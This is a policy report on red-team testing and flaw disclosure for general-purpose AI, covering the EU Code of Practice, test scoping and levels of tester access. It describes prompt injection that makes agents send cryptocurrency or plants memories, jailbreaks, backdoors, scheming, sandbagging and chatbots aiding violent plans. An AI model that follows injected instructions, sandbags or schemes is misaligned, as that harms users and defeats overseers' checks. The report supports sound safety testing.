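# Red-Team Testing and Vulnerability Disclosure for General-Purpose AI, and How Findings Reach Regulators

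## What red teaming and vulnerability disclosure mean for general-purpose AI

Red teaming is adversarial testing of a system to find ways it causes or permits harm. Vulnerability disclosure is the process by which whoever finds a weakness tells the people who can fix it and, usually later, the public. Both practices developed around computer networks and ordinary software. Since about 2023, companies and governments have applied them to general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks, and to the systems that businesses build on those models, such as chat assistants and agents that act on a user's behalf. Red teaming spread quickly, though people still disagree about what the term covers. Disclosure has spread more slowly, partly because AI models fail in ways that ordinary software mostly does not.

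### Red teaming and the testing around it

The term "red teaming" comes from Cold War military simulations in the United States, in which the enemy team was red and the home team blue. Security professionals adopted it for staged break-ins to buildings and networks, and the AI field took it from them, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). In August 2023, thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON tried to make eight language models misbehave, for instance by getting them to reveal a fake credit card number.

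The DEF CON participants tested models by typing, and many were looking for jailbreaks, inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards. CSET objected that this idea of an attack is narrow, because an intruder might also steal the model, corrupt its training data or extract private data through a connected tool. NIST, the US standards agency, has a much broader definition, which almost any organised test would meet. Its glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes a "structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the developer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveyed industry cases and the research literature, and concluded that the term's meaning was unsettled and that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

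A red team can also work on either AI security or AI safety. At a 2024 workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Ilona Cohen of the bug-bounty company HackerOne used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from the outside world and "AI safety" to mean protecting the outside world from AI. A buyer who does not specify which they want may get only one.

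Three other activities overlap with red teaming. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside companies, describes its borders with auditing and content moderation as increasingly blurred. They still answer different questions:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring. It allows comparison between models, but only on problems that somebody thought of in advance. Red teamers change tactics when an attempt fails and go looking for problems that nobody listed. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's experience, adds that red teaming should emulate real attacks on the whole product, beyond the model alone.
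- An audit checks a system against a stated criterion, such as whether it treats demographic groups equally. Audits tend to be periodic. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that a regime built on them has no structured route for problems that users notice after release.
- Monitoring after release draws on what people actually do with a model. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the European Union's voluntary rulebook for developers, give user feedback, bug bounties (rewards for reported flaws) and the watching of public forums as examples of it.

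A red team that finds nothing has shown only that these testers, with this much time and access, found nothing.

### One jailbreak, from flaw to incident

Four terms recur in this field, and a hypothetical example helps distinguish them. Suppose a developer has trained a chat assistant to refuse help with breaking into computer networks, and a tester finds a kind of request that gets past the refusal about one time in five. That is a flaw, a reproducible way in which an AI system behaves harmfully or against its stated rules. A flaw can exist without an attacker or any damage. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts as a flaw anything that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An assistant that flatters a user's delusion also has a flaw, in this case a behavioural one.

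Someone then posts the jailbreak on social media, where strangers can use it, and readers confirm that the assistant's answers work against real networks. The flaw is now clearly a security vulnerability, because an attacker can exploit it to cause concrete harm. If the answers were already good enough to use when the tester found the flaw, it was a vulnerability then too.

An extortionist tries the method on a hospital, but the hospital's own defences stop the intrusion. This is a near miss, because a serious incident could have happened but did not. A serious incident happens a month later, when another attacker succeeds at a different hospital, which loses its admissions system for two days, and patients miss urgent treatment.

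The last step matters most in law. The European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidance that the EU's AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident", and creates no duty to report incidents that are not serious. So under the Act, nobody has to report the failed attack on the first hospital, even though it was probably the least harmful warning anyone would get. Designers of reporting systems can choose to include such events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries, treats how far a risk must have materialised to be reported as one of seven choices in setting up such a system.

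People use these terms less consistently than the example suggests. In the definitions that Longpre and colleagues collected, "hazard" and "vulnerability" both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability". The OECD also applies "hazard" to events, according to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, so the failed attack would count as one. Software security traditionally defines a vulnerability more narrowly, as a weakness that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The jailbroken assistant arguably doesn't meet that definition, because it leaks nothing and keeps running, and the damage falls on a hospital that may never have used it. Cattell and colleagues proposed "flaw" as a separate term because many serious complaints about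 AI, especially about bias, fall outside the software definition.

### The software practice that AI disclosure borrows

Over some 30 years, software companies and outside researchers have developed a practice for handling security flaws called coordinated disclosure. The researcher tells the affected developer first and publishes after an agreed or fixed period. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between researchers and companies, describes the aim as reducing the attacker's advantage while the developer works on a fix.

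*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) sets out a recent official version of the procedure. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the document with the National Security Agency and with Japanese, Dutch and British security bodies. The company begins by publishing a policy on what outsiders may and may not test and where to send reports. The policy should contain a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A researcher who finds something then reports it privately, with enough evidence for the company to confirm it. The company acknowledges the report, ideally within two or three business days, judges how severe the problem is, develops a fix and lets the researcher check it.

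The vulnerability also receives a public identifier, called a CVE number (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a catalogue that dates from 1999), so that a hospital, its software supplier and a government agency know they are discussing the same problem. The full record gives the root cause and a severity score. Finally, the company publishes an advisory telling customers what to do, which anyone can read without logging in.

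A deadline keeps this process moving. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. The centre may publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, or later if the fix means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC considers 45 days already hard for a large organisation to meet. It also argues that waiting for a fix before publishing would backfire, because researchers who see no responsible route to publication often feel forced to publish on their own to put pressure on the company. CISA and its partners add that a long embargo may not reduce risk, because attackers can find the same weakness independently and each additional person who knows about it can leak it. However, a warning without a remedy can help attackers more than defenders.

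### Why the practice fits AI badly

Longpre and colleagues judge AI flaw reporting to be "decades behind" software flaw reporting. The gap is partly due to neglect. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who moved from testing software to testing AI, told the Stanford workshop that software testers had rules about whom to tell about a vulnerability and when, whereas the process in AI was to write a paper and put it online. Such habits can change, but other difficulties come from the models themselves.

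Failures are probabilistic. The same request may draw a refusal many times and a harmful answer once, so a single transcript proves little. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some messages. Reporting one missed message is nearly useless, but reporting a repeatable way past the filter is very useful. There are also failures that a developer would not accept even once. Rare failures are also hard for developers to reproduce. If a failure occurs independently in 1% of attempts, a developer who tries the reported prompt ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may close the case in good faith. A usable report therefore needs the failure rate and the number of attempts. Longpre and Appel propose including both in a standard form in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

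Many flaws in AI models have no patch. A programmer can often close a software hole by changing the faulty code, but an AI developer may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or narrow its purpose, and even then the failure often becomes rarer without disappearing. It is then unclear what counts as a fix for the purpose of a disclosure deadline. Outsiders may also be unable to check the repair, because most consumer models run on the developer's servers, users cannot see which version they are using, and outsiders lose access to the old version once the developer replaces it.

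One jailbreak may work on several developers' models, and Longpre and Appel say that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones. A researcher who tells only one company about such a flaw, and publishes when that company is ready, exposes the customers of other affected developers. Software offers a partial precedent, because CERT/CC coordinates cases that involve many vendors. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors, so the person who found the problem has to warn everyone.

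Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. These developers can release a safer version, but they cannot recall or control the copies people already have. Old software also stays in use unpatched, but its owners usually have a reason to update it, while someone who wants a model that is easy to jailbreak has a reason to keep the old version.

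People also disagree about what counts as harmful output. Most would agree that a bug is a flaw if it lets strangers read a company's files, but they may disagree over a model's answer about a drug dose or its joke about a religion. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is reportable involves normative choices. Cattell and colleagues use the example of Facebook's content-moderation models, whose rules are so intricate that an outsider can submit a report that looks damning but reveals no flaw. The company can also reject a valid report on statistical grounds that no outsider can verify, and both outcomes hurt the public.

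Some practitioners think the contrast is exaggerated. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, told the same workshop that finding AI vulnerabilities is very similar to finding software ones. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon estimated that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities McIlvenny had seen in AI systems. Their view is persuasive for the ordinary code around a model, which existing disclosure processes can handle unchanged, but less so for the model's outputs and actions. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues could cite only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. When researchers found a way around Cylance's AI-based malware detector, CERT/CC issued a public note, but the problem never got a CVE number.

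### Who tells whom

A finding can involve six parties. The developer makes the model and offers it to others. An external tester may work under contract or have no tie to the developer. A deploying business builds the model into its own product, such as a bank's help desk, and users encounter the model there, often without knowing whose it is. A government test institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, examines models but cannot order changes to them, while a regulator can.

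Two channels connect these parties. In principle, anyone who finds a flaw can report it to the developer. Serious incidents and risk assessments go to the state, and the legal duty to report them falls mainly on the developer. The two channels are only weakly connected. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, can send one report to many developers and coordinating bodies at once, but its designers say that it does not format submissions for regulators. A tester's discovery may therefore reach an authority only if the developer passes it on or the tester writes separately. Businesses that deploy a model are easily overlooked in both channels. Carlini gave the example of a weakness in the interface through which a developer sells access to its model. Such a weakness affects every business using that interface, and it is not clear who should tell them.

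### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules on how findings reach regulators. As CSET (2025) explains, it applies to developers of general-purpose models, which it calls providers, and their duties depend on the computation used in training. Developers of models trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations have duties on transparency and copyright. Above 10^25, the law currently presumes "systemic risk", and Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties, and its Safety and Security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign. The European Commission's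 *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Signatories get a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, although the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

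## Deciding what an external red team should cover

The scope of a red-team test is the written agreement on what the testers will and won't attack. No team has time to try everything on a system with millions of users, so the scope largely determines what the test can find. Whoever writes it has to choose which harms to look for, which layer of the system to attack, which users and languages to represent, and which attackers to imitate.

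### The harms on the Code's list

The Code of Practice contains a detailed official list of harms, in Appendix 1 of its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces. Developers who follow the chapter must always assess four "specified systemic risks":

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: the model makes it much easier to build or use such a weapon, or makes the damage much greater. Accidents count as well as attacks.
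- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by automating the search for weaknesses.
- Harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The appendix also lists 37 sources from which a systemic risk might arise. Fourteen are capabilities, such as operating autonomously or recognising an evaluation. Ten are propensities, meaning tendencies such as discriminatory bias or making things up. The other thirteen concern the model's configuration and surroundings, including its access to tools, its number of users and how easily an attacker can strip out its safeguards. The list works well as a checklist for deciding what a red team should cover. A browsing assistant with 100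 million users, for example, matches at least two of the sources, access to tools and number of users.

Developers must also look beyond the four specified risks, and the appendix gives examples such as public mental health, privacy and non-consensual intimate images. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Everyday harms often fail the first condition. A much weaker model can write a scam email or encourage a delusion, so a developer may conclude in good faith that neither belongs in its assessment. The Code's rules on serious incidents cover a wider range of harms, including serious harm to a person's mental health, so a developer may have to report a harm it did not test for.

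The table compares seven everyday harms with the appendix. The middle column is a matter of interpretation.

| Everyday harm | Overlap with the four specified risks | Other mentions in Appendix 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to minors | Manipulation, if it reaches large numbers | Child sexual abuse material, as an example |
| Mental-health crises | Manipulation, in part | Public mental health, as an example |
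| Fraud | Cyber offence and manipulation, at large scale | Not by name; economic security is an example |
| Sexual imagery | None | Child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, as examples |
| Privacy leaks | Cyber offence, if a large attack causes the leak | Privacy and data protection, as an example |
| Discrimination | Manipulation that exploits protected characteristics | Non-discrimination, as an example; bias, as a source |
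| Prompt injection | None directly | Not by name; access to tools is a source |

### What recent tests of everyday harms found

An external red team that checks only whether a model refuses dangerous requests would miss nearly all of the failures that *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) found in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The study tested 25 models on 718 English conversations, with user messages written by clinicians. The models rarely produced anything harmful, and the median model met 94.5% of the criteria for a harmless reply, but it met only 46% of the criteria for calming the situation (de-escalation). In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still left out at least one step that the clinicians wanted, such as pointing to a particular crisis service. The models offered some route to human help in most of these conversations,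 but in 5.5% they offered none at any point.

The evidence on minors supports the same conclusion. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers considered warranted, but it reliably refused explicit sexual role-play. The institute gets some of its funding from industry, including companies whose products it rates. In March 2026, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate and CNN reported that eight of ten popular chatbots had helped testers posing as teenagers plan violent attacks. They collected over 700 responses, and two of the chatbots helped almost every time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

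Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, affects every agent that browses. He and Zharmagambetov (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed 272,000 attempts against 13 models in a public competition. About 3% succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. Developers have since replaced many of those models, so the exact rates are dated. Even a rate of 0.5% is a concern, because one planted web page can reach every agent that visits it. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that criminals are already trying this: the security company Zscaler found websites hiding text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency.

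The available figure for discrimination counts the stereotypes that testers found but doesn't show how often models produce them. In an exercise in Singapore, over 350 people from nine Asian countries drew more than 1,000 stereotypes out of language models in regional languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

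### Which layer to attack

The same harm may need a different test at each layer of the system. The lowest layer is the bare model, with few or no safeguards. Testing it shows what a criminal could obtain after defeating the protections, which matters most for weapons and hacking, but testers need special access from the developer. The next layer is the safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and account monitoring. Here testers try to find out how much effort it takes to get past them. Good safeguards don't change what the underlying model can do, so the Code requires developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk when evaluators bring out everything the model can do.

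Some protections exist only in the finished product. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI later added safety summaries, which carry warning signs from earlier conversations into later ones. The teen mode is a collection of settings, prompts, filters and interface features. A tester who connects directly to a single model would miss all of these and could judge the product less safe than it is.

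The tester could also end up too optimistic, because product features can fail in ways that no test of the model could uncover. For example, testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

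An agent with tools has the largest attack surface, because an attacker can use anything the agent reads. Memory makes the problem worse, since a planted instruction may survive into later conversations. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) described four research teams breaking AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included the browser agent Claude for Chrome and an agent's memory.

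A company that copies its scope from the Code may neglect these upper layers, because the safety chapter applies to models and not to the systems built on them. Developers should still consider the surrounding software and test with the tools they expect the model to have. Testing only the product is also a mistake, because it makes failures hard to repair. For example, safeguards often weaken outside English, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that the cause could be the model, the filters around it or both. By testing them separately, the developer can find out what to fix.

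### Which users and languages to represent

If the scope does not specify which users to imitate, testers will probably imitate people like themselves and stop after a few messages. For a mass-market assistant, the scope should specify at least age, account type, account history and conversation length. Length matters even in short conversations. Rein and colleagues found that models met 74.2% of the weighted criteria in single exchanges but 68.5% in conversations that mostly had three user messages. They also commissioned 20 adversarial conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one small model, and 18 contained at least one violation, most often flattery of the user. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, this result does not show how often ordinary long conversations go wrong.

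An external red team should test age protections with accounts registered as adults as well as accounts registered as teenagers, because testing only the latter would miss children who lied about their age. OpenAI's product is supposed to estimate a user's age from behaviour, but accounts that the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers had registered as adult never switched to the teen experience, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

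*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which institutes and government offices from nine jurisdictions tried two models in ten languages, using over 6,000 newly translated prompts. Safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages, staying within roughly 10–15% of the English results, and protection against jailbreaks was weakest. But the models were fairly small and are now old, and most results rest on a single run. The testers also concluded that literal translation is not enough, because prompts need adapting to each culture.

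Nobody can test thousands of languages in depth. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tiers: full testing for a few priority languages, basic testing for some others and a minimum standard for the rest. It advises testing more languages for jailbreaks, which is sensible because an attacker can use a language that hardly any customer speaks. A crisis test should cover the languages customers use, but languages for a jailbreak test should be chosen by where the safeguards are likely to have gaps. Both tests need native speakers, and tests involving weapons or hacking also need technical experts.

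### Which attackers to imitate

Except for behavioural flaws, the scope should name an attacker for each harm, because what a result means depends on the attacker. If an expert spends a week finding a jailbreak, the developer learns little about what a curious teenager could do, and a teenager's failure doesn't show that a well-funded criminal group would fail. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) recommends imitating the relevant person closely. If the concern is someone inexperienced, the prompts should reflect that inexperience, perhaps by reusing real messages from such people. For systemic risks, the Code also requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it.

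For weapons and hacking, testers need to compare what an attacker can do with the model to what the same attacker can do without it. The Frontier Model Forum calls the difference uplift, meaning how much further someone gets than they could with their existing time, skills and tools. A model that only repeats the first page of search results may break its developer's policy but add little danger. In prompt injection, the attacker targets the user through material the agent reads and never talks to the assistant, so testers need control over the web pages, emails or files that the agent will read.

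### Catastrophic harms or everyday harms

The argument for devoting scarce expert time to catastrophic risks is that a single failure could be enormous and irreversible. The AI Security Institute chose its areas by their potential for harm, and concentrated on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards. It also wanted to work where government has special expertise, particularly national security, and to avoid duplicating others' work. It still kept a team on societal impacts, including psychological ones.

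The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter defend a narrow scope on legal grounds. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter, they write that systemic risk is essentially about capabilities at the frontier, and that they assumed only 5 to 15 developers would have the chapter's duties. They worried that the Act's computation threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. Their argument is about what one set of rules should do, so it doesn't settle what a company should test before releasing a product to the public.

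People who emphasise everyday harms start from the number of users. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For an assistant with 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people. OpenAI cautions that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small changes in method can shift the estimates considerably. The figures also measure how many people are at risk, and the assistant may help many of them. Still, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for new models.

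Multiplying probability by severity does not settle the matter, because nobody can measure the probabilities to within a factor of ten. Suppose bad replies contribute to one death for every 100,000 weeks in which a user shows signs of suicidal planning. With 150,000 such users a week, that is 78 deaths a year. Now suppose the same assistant has a one in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. Both probabilities are invented, and changing either by a factor of ten would make one toll much larger than the other.

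A useful way to decide what an external red team should cover is to ask what another hour of testing would add. Biologists who know about weapons are hard to replace, and a government institute may be the only body with the classified information needed to use their expertise well. So the case for prioritising catastrophic risks is strong for such institutes. It is weaker for a company commissioning a test of a consumer product, if someone qualified has already evaluated the underlying model. The product's age checks, memory and browsing may have had much less outside scrutiny than the model.

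### An invented example: 400 hours to divide

In this hypothetical example, a company's assistant has 100 million weekly users. It can browse the web, fill in forms and remember earlier conversations, but cannot make images. Most customers write in English, Spanish or Hindi. The company can pay for 400 tester-hours, about ten weeks' work for one person. Independent evaluators have already tested the underlying model for the Code's four specified risks. The 400 hours would not have covered that testing, because the Code treats 20 business days as a suitable period for evaluating most systemic risks, and even one tester per risk for that long would need 640 hours.

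| Target | Layer | Hours | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection through web pages | Agent | 70 | Every browsing user is exposed, and an attacker can reach many at once |
| Planted memories and leaks of private data | Agent | 50 | Memory lets an attack persist and stores things worth stealing |
| Mental-health crises and emotional reliance | Product | 70 | Large numbers at risk; failures may appear only in long conversations |
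| Minors, including children registered as adults | Product | 50 | Age checks and parental alerts exist only in the product |
| Weapons and hacking requests | Safeguards | 60 | Very severe harm; the earlier evaluation did not cover this product's filters |
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | Product and agent | 30 | Common crime, with losses that are usually smaller per case |
| Spanish, Hindi and Swahili | Safeguards and product | 40 | Native speakers repeat key tests and look for stereotypes; Swahili is for jailbreaks only |
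| Reserve | Any | 30 | Testers need time to pursue surprises and check repairs |

The scope document should also list what remains untested by the red team, and who covers it if anyone does. Only the earlier evaluation covers loss of control and the bare model's ability to help with weapons. Sexual imagery is excluded because the assistant cannot produce it. The only test for discrimination is the native speakers' search for stereotypes. To find out whether the assistant gives one group worse advice than another, the company would need thousands of paired requests, which is a job for automated testing. No one tests other languages or emotional dependence that builds up over months.

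Even the targets on the list get little testing. If one long conversation takes 90 minutes including notes, 70 hours is enough for 46 of them. Even if all 46 go well and are typical of real conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6.5%. With 150,000 people at risk, that would mean nearly 10,000 bad conversations a week. The testers' job is to find kinds of failure that the company can then measure with a larger automated test.

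Someone more worried about catastrophe might give weapons and hacking 120 hours and take the extra 60 from crises and minors. That would be reasonable if the product's filters were new or the earlier evaluation was rushed, but harder to justify if government testers had just spent weeks on the same filters.

### When to reopen the scope

Under the Code, a developer must update the Model Report, the risk report it gives the AI Office, when something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release. These rules cover systemic risks, but the same triggers suit a product test. The AI Security Institute also includes changes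 outside the company as triggers, such as the discovery of a new way around safeguards.

A model update rarely justifies spending all 400 hours again. The institute begins with automated tests, which take a few days, and adds experts where the results are worrying or surprising. Updates meant to improve safety need the same testing. The Youth AI Safety Institute repeated its prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the teen mode launched and found that some protections had got worse.

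A new tool can make an existing flaw more harmful. If the hypothetical assistant becomes able to make payments, a successful prompt injection could empty a bank account, so the company should revisit injection and fraud before launch. Adding image generation would bring sexual imagery into scope.

Entering a new market changes which languages the assistant uses, which crisis services it should recommend and sometimes how harmful an answer could be. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country with weak controls on biological materials, where information that is fairly harmless elsewhere could give an attacker real help. The company should therefore have local experts review the weapons tests as well as the translations.

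## Choosing the testers and giving them access

After a company sets the scope of a test, it has to decide who will carry it out and what access to give them. These choices affect each other. A developer may give a government institute a version of its model that it would never give a stranger, and an expert who gets only the public product may find little more than an attentive customer would.

### Four kinds of tester

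The table shows the usual pattern. A good or bad contract can change any of the entries.

| Tester | Independence | Skill | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted experts | Low: the developer picks and pays them, and often designs the exercise | Deep knowledge of one field, sometimes with little experience of testing models | Whatever the exercise needs, sometimes a version without safeguards | Little: the developer usually summarises their findings |
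| Specialist evaluation organisations | Depends on their funding and contract | Strong at drawing out what a model can do, usually for a few risks | Often early versions, some with fewer safeguards | Often their own report, after the developer has reviewed it |
| Government institutes | No need of the developer's money, but they rely on its cooperation | Strong, with access to classified knowledge | Often early versions and details of the safeguards | They publish some results and may hold back others for security |
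| Unpaid researchers | High | Very uneven | Usually the public product | Wide, though they may risk losing their accounts |

Contracted experts are most useful for judging whether a model's answer would work in the real world. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an exercise of this kind for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, a version that answers any request, however harmful. They scored how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. Someone who only knows how to write jailbreaks couldn't make that judgement. But OpenAI framed the question and collected the answers by survey, so the exercise was closer to expert advice than to an independent test.

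Specialist organisations use their own methods. METR measures how well models work autonomously, Apollo Research looks for scheming (a model covertly working against its overseers), SecureBio tests for biological risks, and Irregular tests how well models can hack. A buyer may have little choice among them. The Frontier Model Forum noted in a 2025 report on third-party assessment that few organisations can do this work and that people with both testing skill and deep subject knowledge remain scarce.

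The hypothetical company with 400 tester-hours could reasonably hire clinicians and native speakers itself and give the 120 hours on prompt injection, memory and data leaks to a firm that specialises in attacking agents. The clinicians would not count as independent evaluators, but independence matters less for finding and fixing failures than for proving to others that the product is safe.

Some of the partners listed on a test may not have been able to run it themselves. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over a test's design from control of the computing power, data, funding and model access it depends on. They examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the international network of government institutes. Evaluators who designed a test without controlling those resources were rated partially independent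 at best. In the joint exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for one exercise and translated test data, but there is no record of it running a model. The sample is small and the ratings are the researchers' own, but readers of any test report can ask who ran the model and whether the other partners could have repeated the test.

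### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels. Each level specifies what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have to test it.

Access Level 1 is black-box access, in which testers send inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside the model. It still gives them much more than a customer gets. Testers should have the helpful-only version, snapshots from training, the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and a way to switch the filters off. They should also receive the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a description of the safeguards and at least 20 business days for testing. This access lets them find jailbreaks and the more obvious dangerous capabilities, and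 the written reasoning helps them tell a model that refuses a task from one that can't do it. They will probably miss behaviour that only rare inputs trigger, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

At Level 2, called grey-box access, testers can also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and see how the filters respond. They also get log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose a model begins its reply with a telltale harmful word once in 1,000 attempts on average. A tester who collects 1,000 replies has a 37% chance of never seeing it, but the log-probabilities show the 0.1% immediately. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden but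 not removed, so it gives a better estimate of the most an attacker could obtain. It matters most for models that customers can fine-tune or download.

At Level 3, white-box access, testers can read and alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and use its gradients, which show how small internal changes would affect the output. The developer also gives them its full internal test reports and more than 20 business days for testing. Attacks on the internals have exposed harmful behaviour that testing with prompts had missed, and activations may help reveal sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. However, the evidence comes from openly downloadable models. Charnock and colleagues say that outside evaluators have not tried white-box testing on a closed model, so its value there is plausible but undemonstrated.

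The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying levels. In the European Commission's official version, the glossary allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to Levels 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and treat Level 1 as the minimum. That minimum may be too lenient, because the Code's opening recital says that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. By their matching, many frontier models would then need Level 2, which they consider "clearly within reach" for developers.

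Black-box access is enough for most of the product tests in the hypothetical scope, as long as the testers can switch off individual filters and see which layer failed.

### What evaluators have actually received

In its April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, METR warned that it had tested the model in a relatively short time, with only simple agent software, and that it expected more effort to bring out better performance. Its scores were therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of o3's full capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2026) later cited METR's experience in comments on the Commission's draft rules for its own power to demand access. It argued that tests through an ordinary interface cannot reveal some systemic risks.

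Access improved later in 2025, but unevenly. OpenAI let several outside organisations read GPT-5's chain of thought. It also assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings, but METR could not check this without seeing those results. Charnock and colleagues report that the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less to test it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) found that outside assessors still mostly had the same access as the public and depended on companies' goodwill. Some evaluators have had more access. SecureBio has assessed several models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It asks for versions without filters or safety training, and its policy is to state publicly which versions it received and whether they were sufficient. According to OpenAI (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested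 GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 with the model's cyber filters switched off. Both testers have established relationships with OpenAI, so their access is a poor guide to what a newcomer would get.

### What the Code requires before release

Appendix 3.4 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, covers every team that evaluates a model for systemic risk, inside or outside the company. A team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Its members might show this with a doctorate, recognised publications, an established evaluation method they designed, three years of relevant work, or equivalent experience.

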